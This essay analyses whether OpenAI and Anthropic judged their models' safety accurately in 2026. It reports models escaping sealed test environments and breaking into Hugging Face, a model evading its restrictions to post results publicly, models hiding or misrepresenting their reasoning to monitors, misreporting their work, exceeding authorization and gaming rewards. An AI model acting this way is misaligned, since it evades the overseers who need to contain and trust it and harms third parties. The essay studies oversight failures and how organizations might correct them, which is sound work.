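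The full article, which DT Next reprinted, also covers ordinary computer security. In July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had used an Anthropic model to find a way into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's head of information security called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, then later apologized, and the company paid them $6,500. This is some evidence of how OpenAI received bad news, but not of whether it misjudged a model's alignment.

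The monitoring e-mails are relevant because a company that monitors its models poorly will see fewer failures than occurred and may become overconfident. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found instances of unauthorized internet access that it had missed.

The reporters saw the messages, which is better evidence than an employee's memory of a conversation. But they described the executives' answer only briefly, so outsiders don't know which models it concerned, what monitoring the employees wanted, or whether the executives gave other reasons. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article disclosed. An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognized "a need to move faster" on security. The article doesn't quote him denying the exchange.

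Unless someone also wrote down an estimate of the risk, we can't tell from the e-mails whether the executives underestimated the danger or knowingly accepted it. Their answer was about dates rather than danger, which looks like a trade-off. But an executive who thought the chance of a serious escape was one in 10,000 might have given the same answer because she saw no reason to discuss the danger. If the evidence supported a chance of one in 20, she was badly overconfident. Another executive might have known the chance was one in 20 and gone ahead.

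The models caused the damage during testing, so even a very careful decision about public release would have come too late to prevent it. The deadline may have made the tests more dangerous, as well as leaving less time for them.

### What staff told Axios in November 2026

Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, said the models had become difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in tests. They said the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

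Managers had not overruled anyone in this case, because the models were still unreleased. The companies' leaders had expressed similar concerns in public. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits across the industry. The disagreement was mostly about what executives would do next. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

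OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed a recent model's pre-training, the first main stage of training, to improve security. A delay is better evidence of caution than a promise, but Mills didn't quote the spokesperson on how long it lasted or what it cost.

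Anthropic also said, correctly, that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Mills notes that unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack, and researchers warned that internal testing and use carry risks too, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*. If a company shelved a model's public release but still used it to write code and run experiments, the staff who objected would have gotten only part of what they wanted.

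The article doesn't name any of the employees, as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* pointed out. It also found no response from executives to the specific charge about profits. Two dozen people are a small share of two companies' staff, and some of the sources worked at neither company. "Many employees" could mean thirty people or three thousand, though 394 signers of the Pacing the Frontier letter worked at OpenAI.

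After the article appeared, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the following year. Sworn testimony from named witnesses would be stronger evidence than anonymous quotations. For now, the article shows that staff and executives disagree about a forecast. If the executives release these models, the article will become evidence about their judgment, because outsiders could then compare what staff had said with what the companies claimed.

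### Disputes that outsiders never hear about

The reported disputes probably make managers look more dismissive than they are, because the public never sees the failures that delays prevent, which leaves reporters little to write about. Kahn and colleagues mention in a single sentence, without naming the models, that Murati had sometimes delayed releases over commercial teams' objections when safety teams asked for more time.

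Warnings that proved wrong also get little attention, because few reporters look for the employees who gave them and those employees have little reason to come forward. After a disaster, reporters look for an employee who predicted it, and in a large company they will often find one.

Suppose staff at a company raise 100 serious objections over several years. Managers accept 60 and delay or fix the model. They overrule the other 40, and harm follows in 10 of those cases.

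| What happened to the objection | Objections | Chance that the press reports it | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers delayed or fixed the model | 60 | 5% | 3 |
| Managers overruled it and nothing went wrong | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Managers overruled it and harm followed | 10 | 60% | 6 |

A newspaper reader would see 12 cases. Managers would have overruled staff in nine of them (75%), and harm would have followed in six (50%). Across all the objections, managers overruled staff 40% of the time and harm followed 10% of the time.

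Now suppose that another company overrules 80 objections out of 100, that harm follows in 20 cases, and that the press reports them at the same rates. Managers would have overruled staff in 18 of the 19 reported cases. If a reader knows of five cases, the chance that managers overruled staff in all five is about 76% at this company and 24% at the other. Five out of five is therefore some evidence that a company is more like the worse one, by roughly three to one, but a reader who forgot about the unreported cases would think the evidence was much stronger.

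Some reviewers' objections are also better evidence of misalignment than others'. In 2024, some OpenAI employees told Kahn and colleagues that they hoped for less conflict now that coworkers they considered too worried to ever release anything were leaving. Suppose a reviewer objects to 90% of misaligned models and 80% of aligned ones. If a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, her objection raises that chance only to 22%, and a manager could reasonably overrule her. But managers may also start to call a reviewer too worried because she has stopped several of their releases. A list of her past objections and how each turned out would help show whether they are right.

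Other biases keep disputes in which managers behaved badly from becoming public. Kahn and colleagues' sources asked for anonymity because they feared breaking nondisclosure agreements. In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release staff from such agreements so that they could warn the public. Employees who own shares could also lose money by embarrassing their company. Some worried employees never object because they expect to be overruled.

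Fear of dismissal may have grown at OpenAI in October 2026, when it fired three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees, they wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They denied leaking to the press and said they had worked with outside organizations within the company's norms. The letter gives only their side. But they also wrote that until then they could disagree openly and raise safety concerns, and that they were proud of this. They had little reason to flatter OpenAI after being fired, so this is decent evidence that staff often raised concerns there without a public fight.

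The press now reports delays more often than it did in 2024. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after its safety staff found problems was widely reported, for example in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Companies under pressure from regulators and the public have a reason to announce such decisions, so the bias may partly reverse, with readers hearing more about objections that managers accepted.

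Outside assessors could get a fairer sample by asking staff about every objection, including those that had no effect. But the assessors now starting work at OpenAI have limited freedom to publish the answers. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research can't publish findings that rest on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

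## How have companies' safety judgments held up against later events?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests. Both companies had already explained publicly how they controlled their models, and both revised those explanations afterwards. Their statements allow a rough test of calibration if we judge each one by what the company could have known at the time.

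### What OpenAI expected before July

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had run them without their usual safeguards because it expected them to stay inside a sealed environment, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. METR investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

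On 18 August 2026, OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was its most advanced training runs and the internal use of its best models. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so they were outside the work OpenAI considered riskiest.

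OpenAI had some reason to expect trouble. In July, it wrote that it had told the long-running model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and then published the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up when the restrictions blocked them. OpenAI later paused the model, which suggests that it hadn't come to treat such escapes as normal, but it still left other kinds of run unmonitored. Two employees had also warned executives about monitoring months before the attack.

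After the attack, OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its best models could execute code or reach the internet. It then stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, said that OpenAI's researchers were worried because the problem was apparently "more long-term and widespread than they initially thought".

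### Did the repairs hold?

OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had designed its new controls so that a single breach would not be enough to let a model onto the internet. On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration mistake to reach the internet and contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI had only started introducing the new requirements in August, so the finished design might have stopped the model. But OpenAI had restarted its largest run 23 days before the incident, which suggests that it thought its research systems were safe enough.

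OpenAI's monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). In August, OpenAI had set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes, and it expected staff to pause the run if they couldn't rule out a real breach within another 30. The company beat its detection target but took much longer than expected to stop the model.

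If OpenAI had been 95% sure at the end of August that no model would reach the internet without permission in September, the breach would be some evidence that it was overconfident, because a breach was four times as likely if the true figure was 80% as if it was 95%. OpenAI never published a figure, so we can't tell how far off it was.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (凤凰网, 2026). It had its own agents look for weaknesses in the few internet connections it had kept for purposes such as logging. The agents found some in "almost every one of these services", Business Standard reported, so OpenAI had also trusted those connections too much. It now trains its most capable models with no live internet access.

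On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company now controls models from training to release. OpenAI requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training and acknowledged that this slows its releases, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, a structured argument that the job is safe enough to run. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the ones OpenAI approves now are probably less rigorous than those in aviation or nuclear power.

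In July, OpenAI relied on a single sealed environment to contain agents without safeguards. In November, it conceded that several layers of isolation might not hold against a more capable model, a large drop in its stated confidence over four months.

### Releasing Astra and shelving its successor

On 7 August, OpenAI told Axios that it "cannot rule out" that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking ability, and that it would slow the model's development (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). By 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra was at that level. Its caution had been correct, which counts against the idea that the company always assumes the convenient answer.

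The 1 September announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), also called Astra "our most aligned model to date". OpenAI had built a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, that gave models a very hard task and the opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

The difference is too large to be luck, but seeing no attempts in tests doesn't mean Astra would never make one. If OpenAI ran 100 tests and Astra's true rate was one in 100, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no attempts. At that rate, about 12 agents would try in a group of 1,200 like the one in July.

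In the release documents on 3 September, OpenAI also reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, an early version of Astra without its hacking safeguards attacked out-of-scope targets more often than Sol did, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's claim that Astra was better aligned may therefore be true in some situations and false in others.

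OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but announced on 28 September that it wouldn't. In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and had exceeded what users had authorized without asking them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

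This is better evidence of good judgment than either pause, because OpenAI acted on test results about this model before it had harmed anyone. Jain's "didn't quite" suggests a close call. OpenAI also gave up something customers wanted. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. But OpenAI made the decision eight days after the September breach, while it was under unusual scrutiny, and might have released the same model in a quieter month.

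The harm from the delay was moderate. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers therefore got an improved Astra 17 to 47 days later than OpenAI had planned, and could use the September version in the meantime.

According to its system card, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing tests and was better at evading monitors in some of them. Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and credits OpenAI with reporting such regressions plainly. But he thinks similar scores mean the company is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

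OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported its work, then released GPT-6.2, which did worse than GPT-6 on one measure of that reporting. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1, or OpenAI may have relaxed its standard when a rival was about to go public. Outsiders would need all three models' scores on the same test to tell which.

### What Anthropic knew, and when

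Anthropic slowed some of its work before it knew that its models had attacked anyone. In February it discarded three days of training on a model that had started to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these steps and reports that staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and fixed them before using them again.

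Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. But it later acknowledged that this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran. It had relied mostly on those companies to set up the test environments correctly.

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 had "no new concerning alignment properties", and its system card repeated the "very low alignment risk" rating for Claude Fable 5. Later that month, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its hacking tests. On 30 July, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real systems. An outside partner had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet, though the models had been told there was no connection. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational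 failures than to misalignment because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated.

On 14 August, Anthropic said in a report that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios. On 31 August, it disclosed that it had paused hacking tests by outsiders and, for several weeks, training in its riskier environments. Most of that training had resumed by then, so the training pause must have begun around the time of the report or earlier.

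The two statements can both be true, because a company can pause some environments without pausing a whole model. Anthropic told Axios that it had used the pause to add live monitoring and strengthen its test environments (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). However, anyone comparing the two companies in mid-August would have thought that only OpenAI was slowing down, when both were.

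In September, Anthropic published a deeper study of the incidents and withdrew its first explanation. Claude Mythos 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation, but when researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue. The company wrote that "in retrospect, we should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

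Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, from January. Its first search had missed some records, which staff noticed in August while collecting material for METR's independent investigation. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as severe. The company therefore didn't know about the earliest break-in for about seven months, and might have taken longer to find it without inviting outsiders to look.

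The four incidents don't show that the "very low" rating was wrong. None of them involved Fable 5, and Anthropic says that Fable 5's safeguards would have blocked the three it first reported. But Anthropic also wrote that the behaviour was more severe than anything in its system cards and had changed its view of how much harm such flaws can do. Both should make it less sure of every rating it gave before July.

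### Why the tests gave no warning

Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Running more of the usual tests might not have helped. The three incidents in the first search involved six runs out of about 141,000, or one in 23,500. An audit of 1,250 conversations, like the one Anthropic ran on OpenAI's models in 2025, would miss something that rare about 95% of the time.

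The conditions that led to the Mythos 5 incident were rare, but when Anthropic recreated them in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. A single test under similar conditions would probably have revealed the problem. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the rules.

Opus 5 and the newer Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in about 30% of the same simulations. Opus 5 behaved much better than Mythos 5, and Anthropic was right in July that it had no *new* concerning properties. But that careful statement was still too reassuring, because Opus 5 had an old flaw that was more dangerous than the company realized. Anthropic is cautious about these results because the models acted only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

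The same flaw could also mislead the people and programs checking a model. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' written reasoning, it found that the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. Staff who read the same reasoning in July had reached a similarly reassuring conclusion.

### Overconfidence or working checks?

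These events could mean either that the companies were overconfident until outside events forced them to change, or that their checks worked and they made real sacrifices when the checks found problems. Four of the companies' beliefs turned out to be wrong.

| What the company believed | When it learned otherwise | How it found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on its riskiest work | July | Hugging Face announced a break-in |
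| Anthropic's partners had sealed off its hacking tests | July | OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search |
| OpenAI's research systems were safe enough to resume training | September | OpenAI's monitor raised an alert |
| Anthropic's models had sincerely mistaken real targets for simulated ones | September | Anthropic studied the incidents further |

In July, both companies learned of their mistakes after someone else had pointed them out, but in September they found their mistakes themselves. This suggests that their checks improved after the summer, and that neither was looking in the right place in the first half of the year.

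OpenAI wrote in a December proposal for industry-wide limits that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). That may well be true, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the company was overconfident or well calibrated. Either kind of company would pause after its models had attacked a third party, so the pause shows mainly that OpenAI took the incident seriously.

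Sacrifices that a company makes before anything goes wrong are more informative. Anthropic's April freeze is the clearest example, followed by OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. According to InfoCom, Anthropic also said it had delayed the first stage of training on new models by six weeks for reasons unrelated to any incident. This is probably the delay its spokesperson mentioned to Axios in November. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports a similar claim by OpenAI that its August measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. But OpenAI announced those measures after the attack, so outsiders have less reason to rely on its claim.

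Counting failures doesn't settle the question either, because nobody knows how many safety judgments the companies made. If they made 40 in a year, each with 90% confidence, good calibration would predict four failures. If they made only ten, well-calibrated judgments would produce four or more failures just 1.3% of the time. The count of failures could also change, because California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a complaint presents only one side's case, and it doesn't give the number of runs that went as planned.

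All four errors were also overestimates of safety. If a company were equally likely to be too confident or too cautious, the chance of all four being overconfident would be one in 16. But a company rarely discovers that it was too cautious, because nothing happens to correct it when it monitors a harmless model or delays one that would have behaved well. The four errors also weren't independent. Anthropic's incidents all came from tests built by the same partner, and both companies had overlooked the same kind of work, so the table may record two mistakes rather than four.

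The UK's AI Security Institute, which sells no models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for one of its own tests, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions. Across its testing, the institute recorded 19 such actions, most of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. If government testers also failed to foresee what the models would do, then commercial pressure is a less obvious explanation for the companies' mistake, because someone with no stake would have made part of it too. The institute may have expected some misbehaviour, though, since finding it is the purpose of such tests.

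The criticism that both companies should have monitored their tests as closely as their training is easy to make in hindsight, but it is fairer against OpenAI, whose employees had raised the matter beforehand. The best evidence of pressure at Anthropic concerns training. The company found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use for longer. The reviewers may have been biased, or they may have been overwhelmed by many warnings, most of them wrong. Anthropic hasn't published how many warnings they dismissed or how many of those dismissals were right, which would help to show which explanation is correct.

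## Can a company correct its own judgment from the inside?

Anthropic could find out why its reviewers dismissed correct warnings by asking colleagues to re-examine a random sample of the dismissals. A company can also change who makes such judgments, how it pays those people and what happens when they object. Most of these remedies counter only one or two of the three causes of overconfidence (motivated reasoning, schedule pressure and selection for optimism).

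### Safety staff who can stop a release

Testers feel the most deadline pressure when the manager who set the deadline also controls their budget and promotions. Safety staff could report to someone outside the product line, such as a board committee, and have the power to block a release. This mainly counters deadline pressure, because testers would no longer be penalized for missing the date. They would still want their company to do well, and if the company hires them from the same pool as other employees, they may be just as optimistic as them.

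Researchers can't randomly assign companies to have independent safety staff, so the evidence comes from comparing organizations. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) found that US banks with stronger and more independent risk managers before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it. But this may be because cautious banks were more likely to give their risk managers power.

NASA's attempt to make its safety staff independent fell short. After the Challenger disaster, the Rogers Commission recommended a safety office that reported directly to NASA's administrator, and NASA created one. When the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing another seven astronauts, investigators found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle program for their funding.

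Barkett and colleagues want AI companies to give safety staff the power to halt a release, without letting managers under pressure to ship override them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise, but the company's nonprofit parent has more power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that safety is the one narrow area where the nonprofit kept total control when OpenAI restructured, so the nonprofit is accountable for how staff handled the Hugging Face attack.

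Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, is one of its co-founders, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A founder is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, but he also has more of his wealth and reputation tied to the company. Giving him the role therefore protects his judgment from pressure by managers better than from his own wish for the company to succeed.

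### Answering dissent in writing

Two OpenAI employees e-mailed executives about monitoring and got an answer about the schedule. Barkett and colleagues propose that companies record each safety objection, answer it in writing, and send it up the hierarchy, bypassing managers who are under pressure to ship. This would counter the loss of detail that weakened the O-ring warnings as they moved up through NASA.

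Such a rule would be more useful if the reply had to include a probability, so that investigators could later tell whether a risk was misjudged or knowingly taken.

Experiments suggest that real dissenters improve a group's thinking more than people who only play the part. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that groups with a member who genuinely disagreed produced more original ideas than groups with a member who openly acted as devil's advocate. The researchers didn't test whether groups with a real dissenter also made better decisions about risk.

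Dissenters who are entitled to a reply may still fail to change a decision. The US State Department has had a channel for dissenting diplomats since 1971, and officials are supposed to reply to each message. In 2016, 51 diplomats used it to urge military strikes against Syria's government, but the policy stayed the same.

### Why people stay silent

Written dissent helps only if people are willing to write it. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken's *Organizational Silence* (2000) traces employees' silence to managers who fear negative feedback and believe that they know best, that employees are mostly self-interested, and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers make decisions themselves and seldom ask for criticism, so employees conclude that speaking up is pointless or dangerous and pass this belief to new colleagues.

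In a later study, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% could recall at least one important concern that they had felt unable to raise with their bosses. Many feared being seen as troublemakers. The sample was small and the study wasn't about AI, but it suggests that executives should not treat silence as agreement. If six members of a testing team have serious doubts about a model, and each independently has a 20% chance of voicing them, there is a 26% chance that executives will hear nothing.

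An anonymous channel makes speaking up less risky. OpenAI opened a 24-hour reporting line in April 2024. Its policy forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, called the policy the most comprehensive public commitment by a frontier AI company. When AIWI made this comparison, which may now be out of date, Anthropic had published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published nothing.

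California's SB 53 goes further than a company's own promises by requiring large AI developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report the disclosures to their directors at least once a quarter. The law also bans retaliation, but it mainly protects staff who manage the risk of serious incidents, when they report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It may not protect a researcher who thinks her company should be 80% sure that a model is aligned, rather than 97%.

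Anonymity also offers little protection on a team of eight, where colleagues can guess who wrote a complaint. The firing of Korbak, Wang and Balesni may have made OpenAI's staff more cautious about contact with outsiders. The company said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared searches of their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his account. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Even if OpenAI was right to fire him, employees may now be unsure which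 conversations are safe.

### Imagining the failure first

The psychologist Gary Klein proposed the premortem in a 2007 article for managers. Before a project begins, its leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down why, then they take turns reading out their reasons. People who would have kept quiet to avoid seeming disloyal can now look clever by finding a good reason for failure. The exercise addresses silence and motivated reasoning, but a team of optimists may still miss a danger that none of them takes seriously.

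*Back to the Future* (1989), by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, describes an experiment in which people gave more reasons for an event, and more concrete ones, when they had to explain it as certain than when they had to explain it as merely possible. The certainty seems to have mattered more than whether the event was in the past. Klein cited this experiment when he wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, but the researchers didn't check whether the extra reasons were correct.

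Klein later tested the premortem with Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins (2010). They asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and the premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. That effect would help an overconfident team but make a well-calibrated one too pessimistic.

Barkett and colleagues recommend premortems to AI companies, though they offer no evidence from one. In a premortem at Calder, the chief executive might have told her staff, "It is next spring, and Calder 3 has just destroyed a customer's data." Somebody might then have suggested that the model had deleted files it mistook for clutter, and a tester could have checked for that before the release. Anthropic did something related in its 2025 pilot report on misalignment, which examined whether its models' own actions might contribute to a catastrophe. But a company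 that sets out to assess whether a danger is low may think of reassuring arguments more easily than a team that starts by imagining that a disaster has happened.

### Answering to an unknown audience

Staff can also prepare to defend their judgment to someone else. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) reviewed the experiments and found that this reduces bias only under narrow conditions. As in Tetlock's earlier experiments, people must know in advance that they will have to explain themselves. The audience must be well informed and care about accuracy, and people must not know its views. They should also have to justify how they reached the judgment, rather than how it turned out.

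People tend to shift their views towards those of an audience whose opinion they know. Testers at AI companies are usually in this position, because they report to executives they know want to release the model. Calder could instead tell its testers in January that they will present their assessment in June to a reviewer the company will pick by lot from a panel of sceptics and enthusiasts. The testers would then have to anticipate objections from both.

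METR's reviews of Anthropic's February and August risk reports probably came too late to affect how the company's staff thought, because the staff had already written their conclusions. Reviewers who follow the work from the start are more likely to have that effect.

### Keeping score

Google's prediction markets showed that a company can measure its employees' optimism by comparing their forecasts with what happened. Before a release, an AI company could ask each reviewer for probabilities on questions that will be answered within months. For example, reviewers could estimate how likely it is that monitors will flag the new model more often than the old one in its first 30 days, or that an outside tester will get the model to leave a failed check out of its report.

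This addresses both motivated reasoning and selection for optimism, because it shows who is too optimistic, whatever the cause. It also provides more of the scarce data needed to check calibration. Suppose a reviewer answers 20 such questions with 90% confidence in each answer and gets six wrong. A well-calibrated reviewer would get six or more wrong only about 1% of the time.

Feedback of this kind can improve people's judgment quickly. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1980) had volunteers answer sets of 200 general-knowledge questions and say how sure they were of each answer. After every set, the volunteers learned how their confidence compared with their accuracy. Those who began badly calibrated improved a great deal. Almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and it carried over only partly to other kinds of task.

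That last result is a problem for alignment. A reviewer could learn to predict how many flags a model will draw and still be far too sure that it isn't hiding anything, because the important failures are rare and may take years to appear. OpenAI could start by comparing how many flags GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor drew in simulated Codex work with how many they drew in real use.

### A team paid to find the flaw

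A company can employ people whose success depends on showing that a model is misaligned. Motivated reasoning then helps, because they will look for flaws in a passed alignment test as hard as others look for reasons to excuse a failed one. If the company recruits people who are worried about misalignment for this team, it can also offset selection for optimism among its staff.

Anthropic has an Alignment Stress-Testing Team that does some of this. The company's 2025 pilot report concluded that the risk of misaligned actions by its models contributing to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review by the stress-testing team and an external one by METR, which received an unredacted draft of the internal review. Publishing the criticism makes it harder for managers to ignore, although the team's members still work for the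 company they criticize.

The company can also measure how good such a team is by giving it models with known flaws. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the systems that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not.

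A team's record on planted flaws helps show how much to trust its approval of a real model. Suppose a team finds 12 of 20 planted flaws and never raises a false alarm. If a new model has a 20% chance of being misaligned and the team finds nothing, the chance falls to 9%. An executive who assumed the team catches 95% of flaws would think it had fallen to 1.2%. Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, so even 9% could be too low.

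Colleagues may also discount criticism from people whose job is to criticize, as happened to the devil's advocates in Nemeth's research. A stress-testing team is more persuasive if its members believe their objections and sometimes report that they have none.

### Pay that doesn't depend on the release

The auditors in the earlier experiments favoured whoever was paying them, and real professionals do something similar. Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper (2015) asked experienced loan officers in India to assess real past loan applications under different pay schemes. The schemes changed both which loans the officers approved and how risky they judged the applications to be. This is the closest of these experiments to a release decision, because the participants were doing their own job.

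An AI company could pay the people who assess alignment in cash, or in shares of a fund that tracks the whole stock market, so that they gain little from a particular release. It would have to pay more to compete with rivals that offer their own shares. Making employees wait several years to sell their shares would cost less and leave more time for a flaw to appear before they sell. But the loan officers worked less carefully when part of their pay came later. Money is also only one source of motivated reasoning. The Anthropic employee who said his friendships biased him more than his shares would still have that bias on a fixed salary.

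Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that outsiders who evaluate it shouldn't own its shares. It evidently accepts that ownership could affect their judgment, yet many of its own assessors are shareholders.

### Safety work that reassures without informing

A company could adopt all of these remedies and become more confident without becoming safer. *Probative Blindness and False Assurance About Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes safety activities that give people more confidence than their findings about the danger justify. An activity is probative if it can reveal something that would change the safety assessment, for better or worse.

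The Royal Air Force gave itself this kind of assurance about its Nimrod patrol aircraft. Between 2001 and 2005, contractors and officials produced a safety case for the plane, the same kind of structured argument that OpenAI now requires for its research runs. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that those responsible had assumed from the start that the plane was safe because it had flown for decades. The contractor had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, yet the project counted as complete.

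Outsiders commonly examine the final version of an AI model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Such testing also reveals little about whether a company monitors its models everywhere it uses them.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company is containing its models badly during development, and the finished model passes outside tests 90% of the time whether containment is good or bad. A pass is then no evidence about containment, and the chance stays at 20%. If the company's directors take the pass as a sign that its internal work is safe and lower their estimate to 5%, they underestimate the risk.

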